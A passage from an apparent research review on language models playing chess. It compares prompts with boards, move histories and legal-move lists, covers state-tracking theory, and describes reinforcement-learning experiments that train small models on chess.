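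None of this explains why Claude and Qwen3-235B did better without the board. One possibility is that they have trouble reading FEN, so restating the board replaces a task they can partly avoid with one they do badly. That would fit Qwen3-235B, which often misnamed pieces in the single-piece test, but not Claude, which named 98% correctly and still gained almost nine points from the history. DeepSeek-V3.1 read FEN less accurately than Claude and gained only two points. Trouble reading FEN may contribute for some models, but it can't be the general explanation. However, naming one piece is easier than keeping track of the whole board while comparing moves, so Claude's 98% may overstate how well it reads FEN during play.

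Another possibility is that a record of moves is simply a more familiar kind of text. Models see many chess games in training, and a continuation that fits the record is often legal. Liu and colleagues tested something close to this with GPT-4.1 by adding the move history to a prompt that already restated the board:

| Prompt for GPT-4.1, no list | Legal rate | Top-move rate |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 68.4% | 28.4% |
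| Board and history in UCI | 70.2% | 26.2% |
| Board and history in PGN | 75.4% | 34.5% |

PGN (Portable Game Notation) is the usual format for chess games and writes the moves in SAN. Liu and colleagues conclude that the history makes no significant difference and report changes of 1 to 5 points, but PGN raised the legal rate by 7 points and the top-move rate by 6. If they used all 1,000 positions, the PGN gains are too large to be due to chance, but the UCI change could be. They suggest that PGN is closer to what the model saw in training, which could explain the gains, but so could the extra information in SAN. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and it covers only one model.

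Familiar openings can't explain much. The test positions come mostly from games between language models, after an average of 47 moves by each side, so they are unlikely to match a game in the training data. Any help from familiarity would have to come from general patterns, such as which moves tend to follow which.

### Playing whole games from the history

Non-thinking models look worse in full games than in single positions. Without a list, 18.4% of GPT-4.1's attempted moves were illegal when the prompt restated the board, compared with 34.6% when it gave only the move history. The 34.6% comes from just eight games, compared with 106 with the board, and a position in which the model gets stuck can add six illegal attempts. So 34.6% may be too high, but it is a reason not to conclude from the single positions that GPT-4.1 can do without the board.

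Without a list or a board, GPT-4.1's rating fell from 1623 to 1237, with a deviation of 160, and Doubao's fell from 1743 to 1276. Both ratings were below the 1524 of a player that picks legal moves at random in the same arena.

By contrast, o3 won all 16 of its history-only games, and 90.6% of its attempts in them were legal. But 15 of the wins were by forfeit, and the wins took only 19 moves on average, so o3 rarely had to reconstruct a long game. Despite the perfect score, its rating was 1636, well below its 1948 with the board. This is probably because its opponents were weak, so the drop in rating is poor evidence of how much the missing board hurt its play.

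### Following even a few moves

Small models can fail to track the position even over a few moves. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave six small models a FEN and between one and five legal moves in SAN, and asked for the FEN of the resulting position. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and all six scored 0.0%.

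In the example position, Black's capture exd4 changes

```
r1bqkbnr/ppp2ppp/2np4/1B2p3/3PP3/5N2/PPP2PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq - 0 4
```

into

```
r1bqkbnr/ppp2ppp/2np4/1B6/3pP3/5N2/PPP2PPP/RNBQK2R w KQkq - 0 5
```

The player has to find the pawn on e5, remove it, merge the empty squares around it into a single digit, replace White's pawn on d4 with a black one, pass the turn to White and raise the move number. Everything else has to stay the same. A model that can correctly report a black pawn on d4 might still get the digit wrong.

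Hwang and colleagues take the result as evidence that the models lack a reliable internal picture of how chess moves change the board. That seems likely for models of this size, but a score of zero on an all-or-nothing test doesn't show how close they came. A question such as "which piece is on d4 now?" would test whether the models can track the position without also testing whether they can write FEN.

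In *ChessGPT*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023) had earlier found a similar weakness using a more forgiving measure. They asked models to convert a game in UCI or PGN into a FEN and measured how similar the answer was to the correct one. Two baseline models stayed below 10%. That is surprisingly low, because even the starting position would resemble many of the right answers, so the baselines may often have failed to produce a proper FEN at all. Their own models, trained on chess data, did well on both conversions.

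Training can teach a language model to track a chess position from the moves. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal and colleagues (2021) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on chess games written as moves. With enough games, the networks learned to locate pieces and predict legal moves with high accuracy. In a harder version of the task, adding parts of the board to the training text made the networks much better at locating pieces.

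*Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) trained networks only to track the position, using 10 million games from the chess site Lichess with the moves in UCI notation. After every move, the network had to give the contents of all 64 squares and 11 other values, such as the castling rights and move counters. The main score counts a position as correct only if all 75 values are right. On real games, performance had largely levelled off at about 18 million parameters. The Qwen and Llama models that scored zero in Hwang and colleagues' work have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Tracking a normal game therefore doesn't need a huge network, and a general language model that fails at it probably never had to learn it properly.

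Walker and Lyons also replaced the human moves with random legal ones, in games of the same lengths as the real ones. This test still distinguished better designs from worse ones in the largest networks, which had about 43 million parameters. In real games, a player who has lost track of a rook can guess its position from where rooks usually stand, but random games remove most of that help. Liu and colleagues' comparison has no such control, so some of the legal moves that models find from the history may come from guesses about typical positions.

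### The theory of tracking chess moves

There is also a mathematical reason to expect trouble. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) defines chess state tracking as taking a board and a sequence of moves, each written as a start square and an end square, and producing the final board, or a special "null" state if any move was illegal. The definition ignores the rules for draws. This matters because those rules limit the length of a game, and the theory concerns inputs of unlimited length.

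Merrill and colleagues start their proof from a puzzle about five objects in a row. Someone rearranges the objects repeatedly, and the solver must say whether the object that started first ends up first. The set of all possible rearrangements is called S5. They represent the first object with a black rook on a8 and the other four with black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. They then translate each rearrangement into a fixed series of chess moves that shuffles the pieces in the same way. Anyone who can work out the final board can solve the puzzle by checking whether the rook is on a8.

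The translation is easy because it handles each rearrangement separately, so tracking a chess position is at least as hard as the puzzle. In 1989, Barrington proved that the puzzle is among the hardest problems in NC1, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows slowly, with the logarithm of the input length. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, a class where circuit depth stays constant however long the input is. Most researchers believe that TC0 and NC1 are different, but nobody has proved it.

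Tracking the state of a chess game from moves in UCI notation is NC1-complete, so if TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the state for all move sequences of all lengths. Merrill and colleagues show that the same limit applies to several designs that process their input one step at a time, including Mamba.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that a transformer must fail after 94 half-moves, or that it will fail in ordinary games, where five heavy pieces don't keep changing places. In Walker and Lyons's experiments, a transformer with one or two layers did far worse than newer step-by-step designs, but on real games most of that difference was gone by four layers.

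The theorem also depends on the notation. In UCI notation, identifying the moving piece may require tracing a long chain of earlier moves, whereas SAN names the piece. Merrill and colleagues note that SAN may make the tracking easier, which would fit GPT-4.1's better results with a history in PGN.

The limit applies to a single pass through the network, from the input to the answer. A thinking model that writes down the board after each move makes many passes and can read its earlier notes, so the theorem doesn't rule out success. DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao have the right method but go wrong because they make mistakes along the way or lose their place.

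### Prompts that repeat the whole game

In 2023, before thinking models, a common way to get good chess out of a language model was to make the prompt look like a game record. In a blog post that year, Carlini began the prompt with the standard PGN header, which named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players and gave them very high ratings. He then listed the moves so far and had the model predict the next word. After each exchange of moves, he supplied the whole record again. The prompt contained no board, but it gave the history as one continuous text of a kind the model may have seen many times. He thought the famous names and ratings made little difference, though he did not test this.

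This worked best with models that simply continue a text. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, summarises experiments by the blogger Dynomight, who had found that most models played chess terribly. The exception was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which was OpenAI's last available text-continuing model. Dynomight theorised that putting the same task into a chat makes the answers much worse.

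Two changes to the prompt brought GPT-4o, a chat model, almost up to the level of the older model. Dynomight gave it three example positions with suitable replies, and had it repeat all the earlier moves before adding its own. The repetition adds no new facts, but it puts the complete record directly before the answer, much as Carlini's prompt did. Willison also points to a likely source of the skill. According to a 2023 OpenAI paper, GPT-4's training data included games in PGN, and only those by players rated at least 1800.

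Thinking models can try to work out the position from the game record in writing, whereas earlier models mostly continued the record. A restated board saves them that work, which is why they gain so much from it in Liu and colleagues' test. The record still seems to help a non-thinking model, since among the prompts without a list of legal moves, GPT-4.1 did best with the one that gave both the board and the game in PGN.

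The history-only results from 2025 don't show how well the same models would do with the older method. Liu and colleagues spread the moves over a chat in UCI notation, while Carlini and Dynomight used one unbroken PGN record. Testing the PGN record alone on the same 1,000 positions would show how much of the thinking models' loss comes from the missing board and how much from the way the prompt presents the moves.

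## Does a player with a list still use the position?

Listing the legal moves in the prompt turns each turn of chess into a multiple-choice question. It is worth testing whether the player then stops using the position, like a student who answers a reading test from the wording of the options without looking at the passage.

If the player ignores the position and chooses only from the list, its moves should be about as good as random legal moves, or they should follow some feature of the list, such as the order of the entries. Hiding or changing the board should make no difference. A player that uses the position should choose worse moves when the board is missing, and when it has the board, it should sometimes pick a move that can be recognized as good only from the board.

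At least one small model seems to make little use of the position when it has a list of legal moves. Given the board and a list in Liu and colleagues' 1,000 positions, Qwen3-8B nearly always moved legally but found one of the three best moves in only 13.4% of them, compared with 14.8% for a random player. This is consistent with Qwen3-8B's trouble reading FEN. The eight larger models all beat the random player, with top-move rates from 24.9% for Qwen3-235B to 58.7% for o3.

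Most of these rates have more than one explanation. Liu and colleagues also tested Maia-1100, a chess program designed to play like a human amateur, and its top-move rate was 78.3%. Suppose a player chooses as well as Maia in a share u of the positions and picks at random from the list in the rest. Its top-move rate is then

0.783u + 0.148(1 − u)

which matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 26.1% when u is about 0.18. A player that looks at the board every time but understands it poorly could get the same score. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change what the player sees, or at least read what it writes.

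### Models that answer at once

Liu and colleagues read the answers and report that non-thinking models given a list of legal moves, such as Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, often skip the analysis and just give a move. Without the list, the same models go through the pieces and compare candidate moves. Liu and colleagues suggest that the list may keep models from playing as well as they could. But they show only one position, with answers from Qwen3-235B, and don't count how often models skip the analysis, so it could be rare or common.

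The position comes from the Sicilian Defence, with White to move:

```
rnbqkbnr/pp2pppp/3p4/8/3pP3/5N2/PPP2PPP/RNBQKB1R w KQkq - 0 4
```

Black has just captured a pawn on d4, and White would normally recapture with the knight (f3d4). Given a list of all 37 legal moves, Qwen3-235B answered e4e5 and wrote nothing else. This gives away a second pawn, because Black's pawn on d6 can take on e5. If White's knight then recaptures, Black's queen gives check from a5 and wins the knight.

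Without the list, the model wrote a long but poor analysis and chose the bishop move f1c4, which is better. It called the material equal when White was a pawn down, rejected the normal recapture because of a queen move that Black's own pawn makes impossible, and praised e4e5 as a strong move. The model clearly tried to use the position, but it made so many mistakes that the better move may be partly luck.

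The position can influence even a bare answer, because a language model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first word. Bullet mode, which forbids reasoning, gives some idea of how much. With the board and a list, GPT-4.1's top-move rate was 25.0% in Bullet, well above random, and only slightly higher, at 25.9%, when it could reason first.

Qwen3-235B's instant answers were much weaker. Its top-move rate was 17.8% in Bullet, only slightly better than random, and 24.9% when it could reason. If the list had made it answer at once nearly every time, allowing it to reason would have made little difference, so it must have analysed a fair number of the positions despite the list. The two figures also suggest that this model gets little from the board when it skips the analysis.

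### Hiding the board and keeping the list

A more direct test is to remove the board from the prompt. Liu and colleagues ran the same 1,000 positions in the chat format described earlier, giving each model the legal moves and the move history but no board. The last column of the table below shows the share of each model's lead over the random player that remained without the board.

| Model | Legal rate, history and list | Top-move rate, board and list | Top-move rate, history and list | Lead over random kept |
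|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.4% | 58.7% | 46.9% | 73% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 97.8% | 39.1% | 32.1% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.7% | 37.6% | 30.4% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.7% | 32.7% | 22.7% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.5% | 26.7% | 26.0% | 94% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.2% | 26.1% | 23.9% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.8% | 25.9% | 20.1% | 48% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.1% | 24.9% | 19.9% | 50% |

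A player with a list can move legally without knowing the position. Doubao and DeepSeek-R1 could hardly ever write out the board from the move history, yet both played legal moves at least 94% of the time when given the list.

All eight models chose worse moves without the board, and for six of them the drop is too large to put down to chance. A player that chose from the list alone would have done equally well with or without the board, so these six were using the position at least some of the time. The chat format could account for part of the drop, but it is unlikely to explain o3's 12-point drop.

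The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 are harder to interpret. Their drops could be chance, and DeepSeek-V3.1's move advantage rate, which compares each move with the average legal move, rose from +18.6% to +27.2%. DeepSeek-V3.1 may still have used the position. Its top-move rate stayed well above random, perhaps because it worked out enough of the board from the move history, which determines the position. It could equally have relied on habits that need no board, such as moving towards the centre. This experiment can't separate the two explanations because a history-only prompt still contains the information needed to reconstruct the board.

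Liu and colleagues ran the reverse test on GPT-4.1 by adding information to the prompt. With the board and a list of legal moves, its top-move rate was 25.0%. Adding the move history raised this to 29.0% in UCI and 28.7% in PGN. A player picking blindly from the list would not benefit from the history, so the rise is mild evidence that GPT-4.1 uses more than the list. However, the rise is only about twice what chance would typically produce, and two runs with nearly the same prompt differed by one percentage point. PGN did no better than UCI here, although it did clearly better without a list.

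### Whole games with a list and no board

In full games, removing the board made less difference when the players had a list of legal moves. With a list, GPT-4.1 was rated 1699 when given the history and 1686 when given the board. Without a list, its rating was almost 400 points lower when it didn't have the board. The table shows the four models that played with a list under both conditions, history and board, and were free to reason in both. It also shows the games drawn by fivefold repetition.

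| Model | Rating, board and list | Rating, history and list | Fivefold repetition, board and list | Fivefold repetition, history and list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 1830 | 1687 | 0 of 60 games | 8 of 24 games |
| GPT-4.1 | 1686 | 1699 | 16 of 182 | 18 of 60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1654 | 1625 | 3 of 74 | 6 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1553 | 1437 | 15 of 174 | 0 of 24 |

None of the rating differences is large compared with the uncertainty in the ratings. Doubao and DeepSeek-V3 may well have played worse without the board, but 24 games each are too few to be sure. Ratings in this arena are also a crude measure of playing skill, because many games end in long draws or forfeits that have little to do with choosing good moves.

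The repetitions are more revealing. Doubao, GPT-4.1 and Claude repeated positions far more often with the full history and no board than with a board and only the latest ten moves, even though the full history contains everything a player needs to notice that a position is about to recur. They seem to have moved a piece back and forth because the move was in the list and they found nothing better. The chat format would make this worse, since a run of repeated moves is an easy pattern for a language model to continue. The missing board can't explain the whole count, though, because a losing player has a good reason to repeat moves and it takes both players to repeat a position.

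DeepSeek-V3 goes the other way, with no repetitions in 24 games. I would not lean on that zero.

Liu and colleagues record all 12 of its draws, and every draw by five other low-rated players, as games where neither side had enough pieces left to force checkmate. This looks more like a default entry than a count of how the games ended.

### Training on the board, the record or both

Hwang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B to solve chess puzzles with a list of legal moves in the prompt. They gave the models the FEN, the game record in PGN, or both, and puzzle accuracy was about the same with all three.

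It seems unlikely that the models got the same information from both formats. To use the game record, a model has to follow the whole game up to the puzzle, and before this training the same models scored zero when asked for the FEN after only a few moves.

More likely, the position contributed little in any format and the models worked mostly from the list. The record of moves might also have helped because its end shows which piece has just moved, and a puzzle usually starts just after the opponent has made a mistake. That could make up for the missing board even if the models didn't track the position.

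The trained models still did better than random guessing. The best of them solved 25–30% of the puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right. Liu and colleagues' random player solved 0.7% of a different sample from the same collection. If the models made little use of the position, the list itself must have helped them choose.

### What the entries reveal

Hwang and colleagues write the list in SAN, which marks a capture with "x", a check with "+" and checkmate with "#". One of their positions has White's queen on g6, a white rook behind it on g1 and Black's king in the corner on h8. The list has 44 entries. These are the first seven, with the UCI equivalents underneath:

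```
Qg8+  Qe8   Qh7+  Qg7#  Qf7   Qxh6+ Qxf6+
g6g8  g6e8  g6h7  g6g7  g6f7  g6h6  g6f6
```

A player who knows that "#" marks checkmate can win this game without looking at the board. UCI notation doesn't mark checkmate, so the player has to work out that the rook protects the queen on g7 and that the king has nowhere to go.

A trained Qwen2.5-3B found Qg7#, but its written reasoning suggests it didn't see the mate on the board. The reasoning places Black's king in the centre, calls the mating move risky and discusses a separate move, Qg7+, that doesn't exist. The model may well have chosen the move because the # in the list marks checkmate. But written reasoning is an unreliable guide to how a model reached its answer, and this is a single example.

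The symbols are much less help in another of their positions:

```
6k1/1r3p2/4p1p1/3pQ2p/3r3P/8/5PP1/6K1 w - - 2 35
```

In one position, a trained Qwen2.5-7B made poor use of both the board and the symbols in the move list. White's queen on e5 could take an undefended rook with Qxd4. The list marked seven of its 26 moves as captures or checks, and all of these except Qxd4 lost the queen for a pawn or for nothing. The model chose one of the losing moves, Qxd5, which takes a defended pawn. It had grouped Qxd4 with the quiet, defensive moves, and it described Qc7 as a check although the list had no "+" on that move.

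A player given a list of legal moves in SAN can look quite competent without ever reading the FEN. A player that knows no chess could always choose a move marked "#" if there is one, otherwise one marked "x", otherwise any move. It would give mate in the first position. In the second, it would have one chance in four of winning the rook and would otherwise lose its queen. In the running example, where Black's knight on c6 is pinned, it would play exd4, which is a good move and the only capture in the list.

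Hwang and colleagues also found that the same two models learned to solve puzzles when trained with SAN but did far worse when trained with UCI. They suggest that the models had seen much more SAN before this training, since most written chess uses it. Another possible explanation, which they neither raise nor test, is that SAN's symbols give away many of the answers.

That could matter a lot in puzzles, because their solutions are often checks, captures or mates. Of the 1,008 puzzles Liu and colleagues sampled from the same collection, 308 were mating puzzles. Hwang and colleagues split each solution into separate training positions, so a puzzle that ends in mate contributes a position where "#" marks a winning move. Training that rewards good moves would quickly teach a model to pick that entry. A UCI list has no such marks to learn from.

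Both explanations could be partly right, and SAN also names the moving piece, so the model doesn't have to look it up on the board. Removing only the symbols from the SAN list would help separate them. If Qg7# became Qg7 and the models still learned, familiarity or the piece names would be the better explanation. Adding the symbols to UCI, as in g6g7#, would be the reverse test. The symbols should also help most on mating puzzles, and a breakdown by puzzle type would show whether they do.

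None of this can explain the above-random play in Liu and colleagues' tests, because their lists are in UCI. But a UCI list still contains a lot of information about the board. In the running example, all five moves from c8 lie on one diagonal, so the piece there is almost certainly a bishop. The only move from e5 is e5d4, one step diagonally forward for Black, which is how a pawn captures, so White probably has a piece or pawn on d4. A careful reader could reconstruct much of Black's side this way, but not the pinned knight, which has no legal moves and so isn't in the list.

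The list and the board can also be more useful together than either is alone. Liu and colleagues show their own chess model, a trained version of Qwen3-8B, in an endgame with White's king on h5 and a black bishop on h4. The list includes h5h4. The board shows that this move captures a bishop, and the move's presence in the list guarantees that the bishop is undefended, because a king may not take a defended piece. Early in its training, the model described h5h4 as an ordinary king move and gave check with its rook instead. Later it recognised the capture and chose it. The researchers picked these samples to show progress, but the later answer is hard to explain without the board, since nothing in the entry h5h4 marks it as a capture.

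### The order of the list, and sharper tests

The answer to a multiple-choice question may also depend on where an option appears. The move lists printed by Liu and colleagues and by Hwang and colleagues follow the same order, as does the chess prompt in *AutoHarness* (2026), a paper on having language models write the harness code. Moves by pieces other than pawns come first, starting with the pieces nearest the eighth row, and pawn moves come last.

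The order of the list is therefore related to the position. It starts with White's most advanced pieces when White is to move, and with the pieces still at home when Black is. A model that favoured moves near the top of the list would tend to press forward as White and move its back-row pieces around as Black, and an observer might mistake this for a style of play.

In the five answers above where the full list is known, the models chose the 27th of 37 entries, the 4th of 44, the 11th of 26 and, in the endgame with the bishop on h4, first the 1st and later the 14th of 19. Only one of the five was the first entry, but five answers are too few to rule out some preference for it. A tester could measure this by showing the same position many times, both with the list shuffled and with its order fixed, and comparing how often the chosen move changes. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Hwang and colleagues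 vary the order in their comparisons.

 

Removing the board entirely would be a stricter test than replacing it with the history. *AutoHarness* instead keeps the drawn board in its chess prompt and deletes the list. Kolasani and colleagues' harness is closer to the stricter test because each turn starts a new conversation with no earlier moves. In one of their variants, the prompt always includes the legal moves, but the model has to request the board. A model that moves without requesting it is choosing from the list alone. Counting those turns would show how often the list is enough for a model to choose a move, and comparing its moves with and without the board would show what the board adds.

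That variant has a small leak, because the error message after an illegal move contains the FEN regardless of what the prompt normally shows. This should rarely matter when players have a list of legal moves, since they make few illegal ones, but it would matter more in a version without the list.

A tester could also add illegal moves to the list as decoys. In the running example, the obvious decoy is c6d4, in which the pinned knight captures the pawn. Choosing it would not prove that the player ignored the board, because the prompt presents every listed move as legal. Adding a second decoy, c6b8, which is also illegal but only retreats the knight, would make the test more informative. A player that clearly preferred c6d4 to c6b8 would probably have noticed the pawn on d4, even if it had missed the pin.

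The cleanest test keeps the list the same and changes the board. In the position where Qxd4 wins a rook, put an extra black pawn on c5:

```
6k1/1r3p2/4p1p1/2ppQ2p/3r3P/8/5PP1/6K1 w - - 2 35
```

White has the same 26 legal moves, with the same symbols in the same order. But the new pawn defends the rook, so Qxd4 now loses the queen for a rook. A player that reads the board should take the rook in the first position but not in the second, while a player that uses only the list cannot tell the positions apart.

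## Do models trained with a list learn the rules?

Models trained with a list learn some of the rules. Liu and colleagues trained two small models on chess, probably with the legal moves in most of the prompts. After training, both models gave a legal move without a list in more than 85% of positions, up from less than 10%. But both chose much worse moves without the list than with it. One of them also played full games without the list, and its final rating was slightly lower than that of a player that chose moves at random.

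### How a model learns from its own moves

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers of its own for each position, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In chess, the scores can come from an engine or from a value network, a neural network that estimates the chance of winning after a move.

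Liu and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues both use a method called GRPO, with eight answers per position. In its simplest form, an answer with reward r_i gets the credit

r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_8)/8

Training raises the probability of answers with positive credit and lowers the probability of the others. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from that position.

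Hwang and colleagues trained models on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles, each shown once. A value network scored the chosen move between 0 and 1, with small bonuses for correct formatting and for writing in English. With a list of legal moves in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B improved until they solved 25–30% of the test puzzles, while chess programs rated 1800 solve about two-thirds. Without the list, neither model made meaningful progress.

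The researchers always tested a model with the same kind of prompt it had in training. Their results therefore show that the list helped the models learn, but not whether they learned the rules from it.

### Is too little feedback the problem?

Hwang and colleagues take the failure without a list as a sign that the models know too little about chess. A more specific explanation is that a model gets little useful feedback when it rarely finds a legal move. In the example position with the pinned knight, seven of the eight answers might be illegal, such as Nxd4, and the eighth might be Qg5, which loses the queen. If illegal moves earn nothing, Qg5 still scores above the average, so training makes it more likely. With a list, the eight answers would probably include several legal moves, and Qg5 would score worse than a sensible one such as exd4.

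Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) found in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is closely related to one of Hwang's models, gave a legal move only 8% of the time without a list. At that rate, if the eight attempts were independent, at least one would be legal in 49% of positions, but two or more would be legal in only 13%. The model would get fairly regular feedback on legality and very little on which of two legal moves is better.

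Hwang and colleagues don't test this explanation. They don't report how often models made legal moves in the runs without a list, and puzzle accuracy could stay the same while a model slowly learned to move legally. The training was also short, at 150 steps of 128 positions, while Liu and colleagues used 1,750 steps of the same size.

Two other results fit the explanation. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B failed to learn, even with a list, when Hwang and colleagues rewarded only the best move. Liu and colleagues rewarded only the three best moves, and training quickly collapsed. They suspect that rewards were too rare.

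Dionisopoulos and colleagues avoided the problem by starting with supervised training, which raised the rate of legal moves without a list from 8% to between 34% and 60%, depending on the training data. Reinforcement learning, also without a list, then raised it to between 67% and 93%. This kind of training therefore doesn't require a list. But the supervised stage also taught the model about chess, and the researchers didn't try reinforcement learning on the untrained model, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of too little feedback from that of too little knowledge.

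### Two players tested with and without the list

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Seed-Coder-8B, two of the weakest players in their arena, in three stages. The models first learned from about 12,000 examples of chess discussion and simple board exercises. They then imitated about 21,000 answers from stronger models, all of which ended in one of the engine's three best moves. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 56,000 positions from human games, with the reward

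0.1 × format + 0.3 × legal + 0.6 × top move

Each term is 1 if the answer qualifies and 0 if it doesn't. A readable but illegal move earns 0.1, an ordinary legal move 0.4 and a top move 1. With the legal moves listed in the prompt, a model can earn at least 0.4 just by copying any entry.

Most training prompts probably included the list, but some may not have, and the paper doesn't state which did. The prompts for the imitation stage resemble a template in which the list is optional, and the answers came from arena games in which most players had one. The template has roughly 400 tokens or a little more without a list and about 550 with one. The main set of training prompts averaged 575 tokens in one of the paper's tables and 524 in another. The only complete prompt shown from the reinforcement stage has a list.

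The table shows the results on the same 1,000 positions as before:

| Model | Legal rate with list | Legal rate without | Top-move rate with list | Top-move rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 96.2% | 9.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, supervised stages only | 96.9% | 66.3% | 23.4% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, fully trained | 92.9% | 87.6% | 40.2% | 20.2% |
| Seed-Coder-8B, untrained | 59.3% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 1.0% |
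| Seed-Coder-8B, fully trained | 99.5% | 85.1% | 29.5% | 12.4% |

Without a list, the fully trained Qwen3-8B moved legally more often than GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its top-move rate was half what it was with the list. Illegal moves explain little of this drop. With the list, 43% of its legal answers were top moves. If that share had held without the list, its top-move rate would have been about 38%, but it was 20.2%.

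### Rules learned, or a habit tied to the prompt?

The rise in legal moves is good evidence that the models learned something about the rules, even if most training prompts included a list that let them earn the reward for legality without learning how the pieces move. Qwen3-8B also improved at listing the legal moves of a single piece, which its training did not specifically cover. Its precision rose from 14.1% to 52.6%, and it named the right piece 79% of the time, up from 36%.

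Most of that improvement came from the supervised stages. Reinforcement learning raised precision on single pieces only from 51.9% to 52.6%, while the legal rate in whole positions went from 66.3% to 87.6%. The model may have learned to pick the kinds of moves that are usually legal without getting much better at working out which moves are legal.

The model's skill at choosing moves seems to depend much more on the prompt. With a list of legal moves, reinforcement learning raised the share of top moves among legal answers from 24% to 43%. Without a list, the share rose only from 20% to 23%, which could be chance. However, the legal answers without a list covered more positions after this training, perhaps including harder ones, so the comparison may understate the model's progress. For the trained Seed-Coder-8B, the share without a list was 14.6%, about the same as the 14.8% for random legal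 moves.

The drop was similar on chess puzzles. The trained Qwen3-8B solved 10.5% with a list of legal moves and 3.4% without one. But GPT-4.1 solved more without the list (15.9%) than with it (7.2%), and o3 did about equally well either way. Removing the list doesn't necessarily hurt a player that can work out the legal moves itself.

The trained model probably depends on the list because it uses it as a checklist. In one printed answer from late in training, it comments on the listed moves one by one and then compares the most promising. Without the list, it has to come up with candidate moves itself, which it does unreliably. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model may still rely on memorization rather than real strategic understanding, and that such understanding may be beyond a model with 8 billion parameters.

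Gaps in its knowledge of the rules also matter when it looks past the current move. In another late answer, the trained model considers this position, with White to move:

```
2bq2k1/5p2/p4rn1/1pb1pNQ1/2p1P1P1/2P5/PPB2PN1/4R1K1 w - - 1 30
```

White's queen on g5 can take the rook on f6, but Black's queen on d8 can then recapture. The model instead predicts that Black's knight on g6 will recapture, although a knight can't move one square sideways. It then wrongly calculates that White can win Black's queen, and takes the rook. Liu and colleagues present this answer as a sign of deeper calculation, but it also shows that the model still made basic mistakes about how pieces move.

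Models can also learn to play legal moves more often without choosing better ones. Liu and colleagues trained the same supervised model with a reward based on a move's rank among all the legal moves. Without a list, the legal rate rose to 84.0%, but the top-move rate fell to 10.8%. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports a similar result for another chess model. Reinforcement learning reduced the model's illegal moves and stopped it from claiming false checkmates, but the quality of its moves levelled off.

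### Full games without the list

With a list, the trained Qwen3-8B had a rating of 1776 after seven wins, nine draws and no losses. All seven wins were by checkmate. Without a list, its rating was 1472, compared with 1524 for the random player, but that difference is well within the uncertainty for 16 games. All seven wins and nine losses without a list were forfeits, and the losses came after an average of six moves. The trained Seed-Coder-8B reached 1614 with a list, up from 1009 before training, but has no rating without one.

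In the games without a list, 30.7% of Qwen3-8B's attempted moves were illegal, a far higher share than on the single positions. Most of this excess probably comes from a few positions where it got stuck. Judging by the length of the games, it made roughly 160 legal moves and 70 illegal attempts. It forfeited nine games, each after six failed attempts in one position, which accounts for 54 of the 70. In the other positions, where it did find a legal move, only about 9% of its attempts were illegal.

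### Teaching the board first

Another approach is to teach a model to read and update the board before teaching it to play. The first stage of Liu and colleagues' training includes 3,000 exercises of this kind, such as turning a game record into a FEN. When no list was given, skipping that stage lowered the supervised model's legal rate from 57% to 51%, and the model then failed to produce valid answers during reinforcement learning. However, the stage also contains general chess discussion, so the board exercises may not be what helped. The six-point difference is also somewhat uncertain, because the main results give the full supervised model a legal rate of 66.3%, not 57%.

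Dionisopoulos and colleagues compare several kinds of supervised training more directly. Their prompts contain the board as a grid of letters but no list of legal moves, and the model answers with a move in UCI notation. They score each legal move by its rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, so random legal moves would average about 0.5.

| Supervised training data | Legal rate before reinforcement | Legal rate after | Average rank before | Average rank after | "Trivial" moves after |
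|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger model's answers | 37% | 73% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 48% |
| Facts about the board | 44% | 72% | 0.59 | 0.54 | 40% |
| Best moves | 44% | 93% | 0.64 | 0.71 | 31% |
| Best lines of several moves | 48% | 85% | 0.62 | 0.63 | 64% |
| Best moves plus a mix of other data | 60% | 90% | 0.60 | 0.71 | 14% |

The board facts include whether a move is legal, which pieces are under attack and how many moves a piece has. Training on these facts gave about the same final legal rate as imitating a stronger model, but the moves were worse. Training on best moves gave a much higher legal rate and much better moves. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that to predict a good move, a model has to learn many of the same facts, along with some strategy.

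The best lines contain four to six half-moves, so the model must keep track of a changing board to predict them. Training on these lines produced weaker moves than training on single best moves, but it made the reinforcement stage more stable in the researchers' larger runs. It also kept the model's written reasoning consistent with its chosen move, whereas a model trained only on best moves often chose a move that had little to do with its reasoning.

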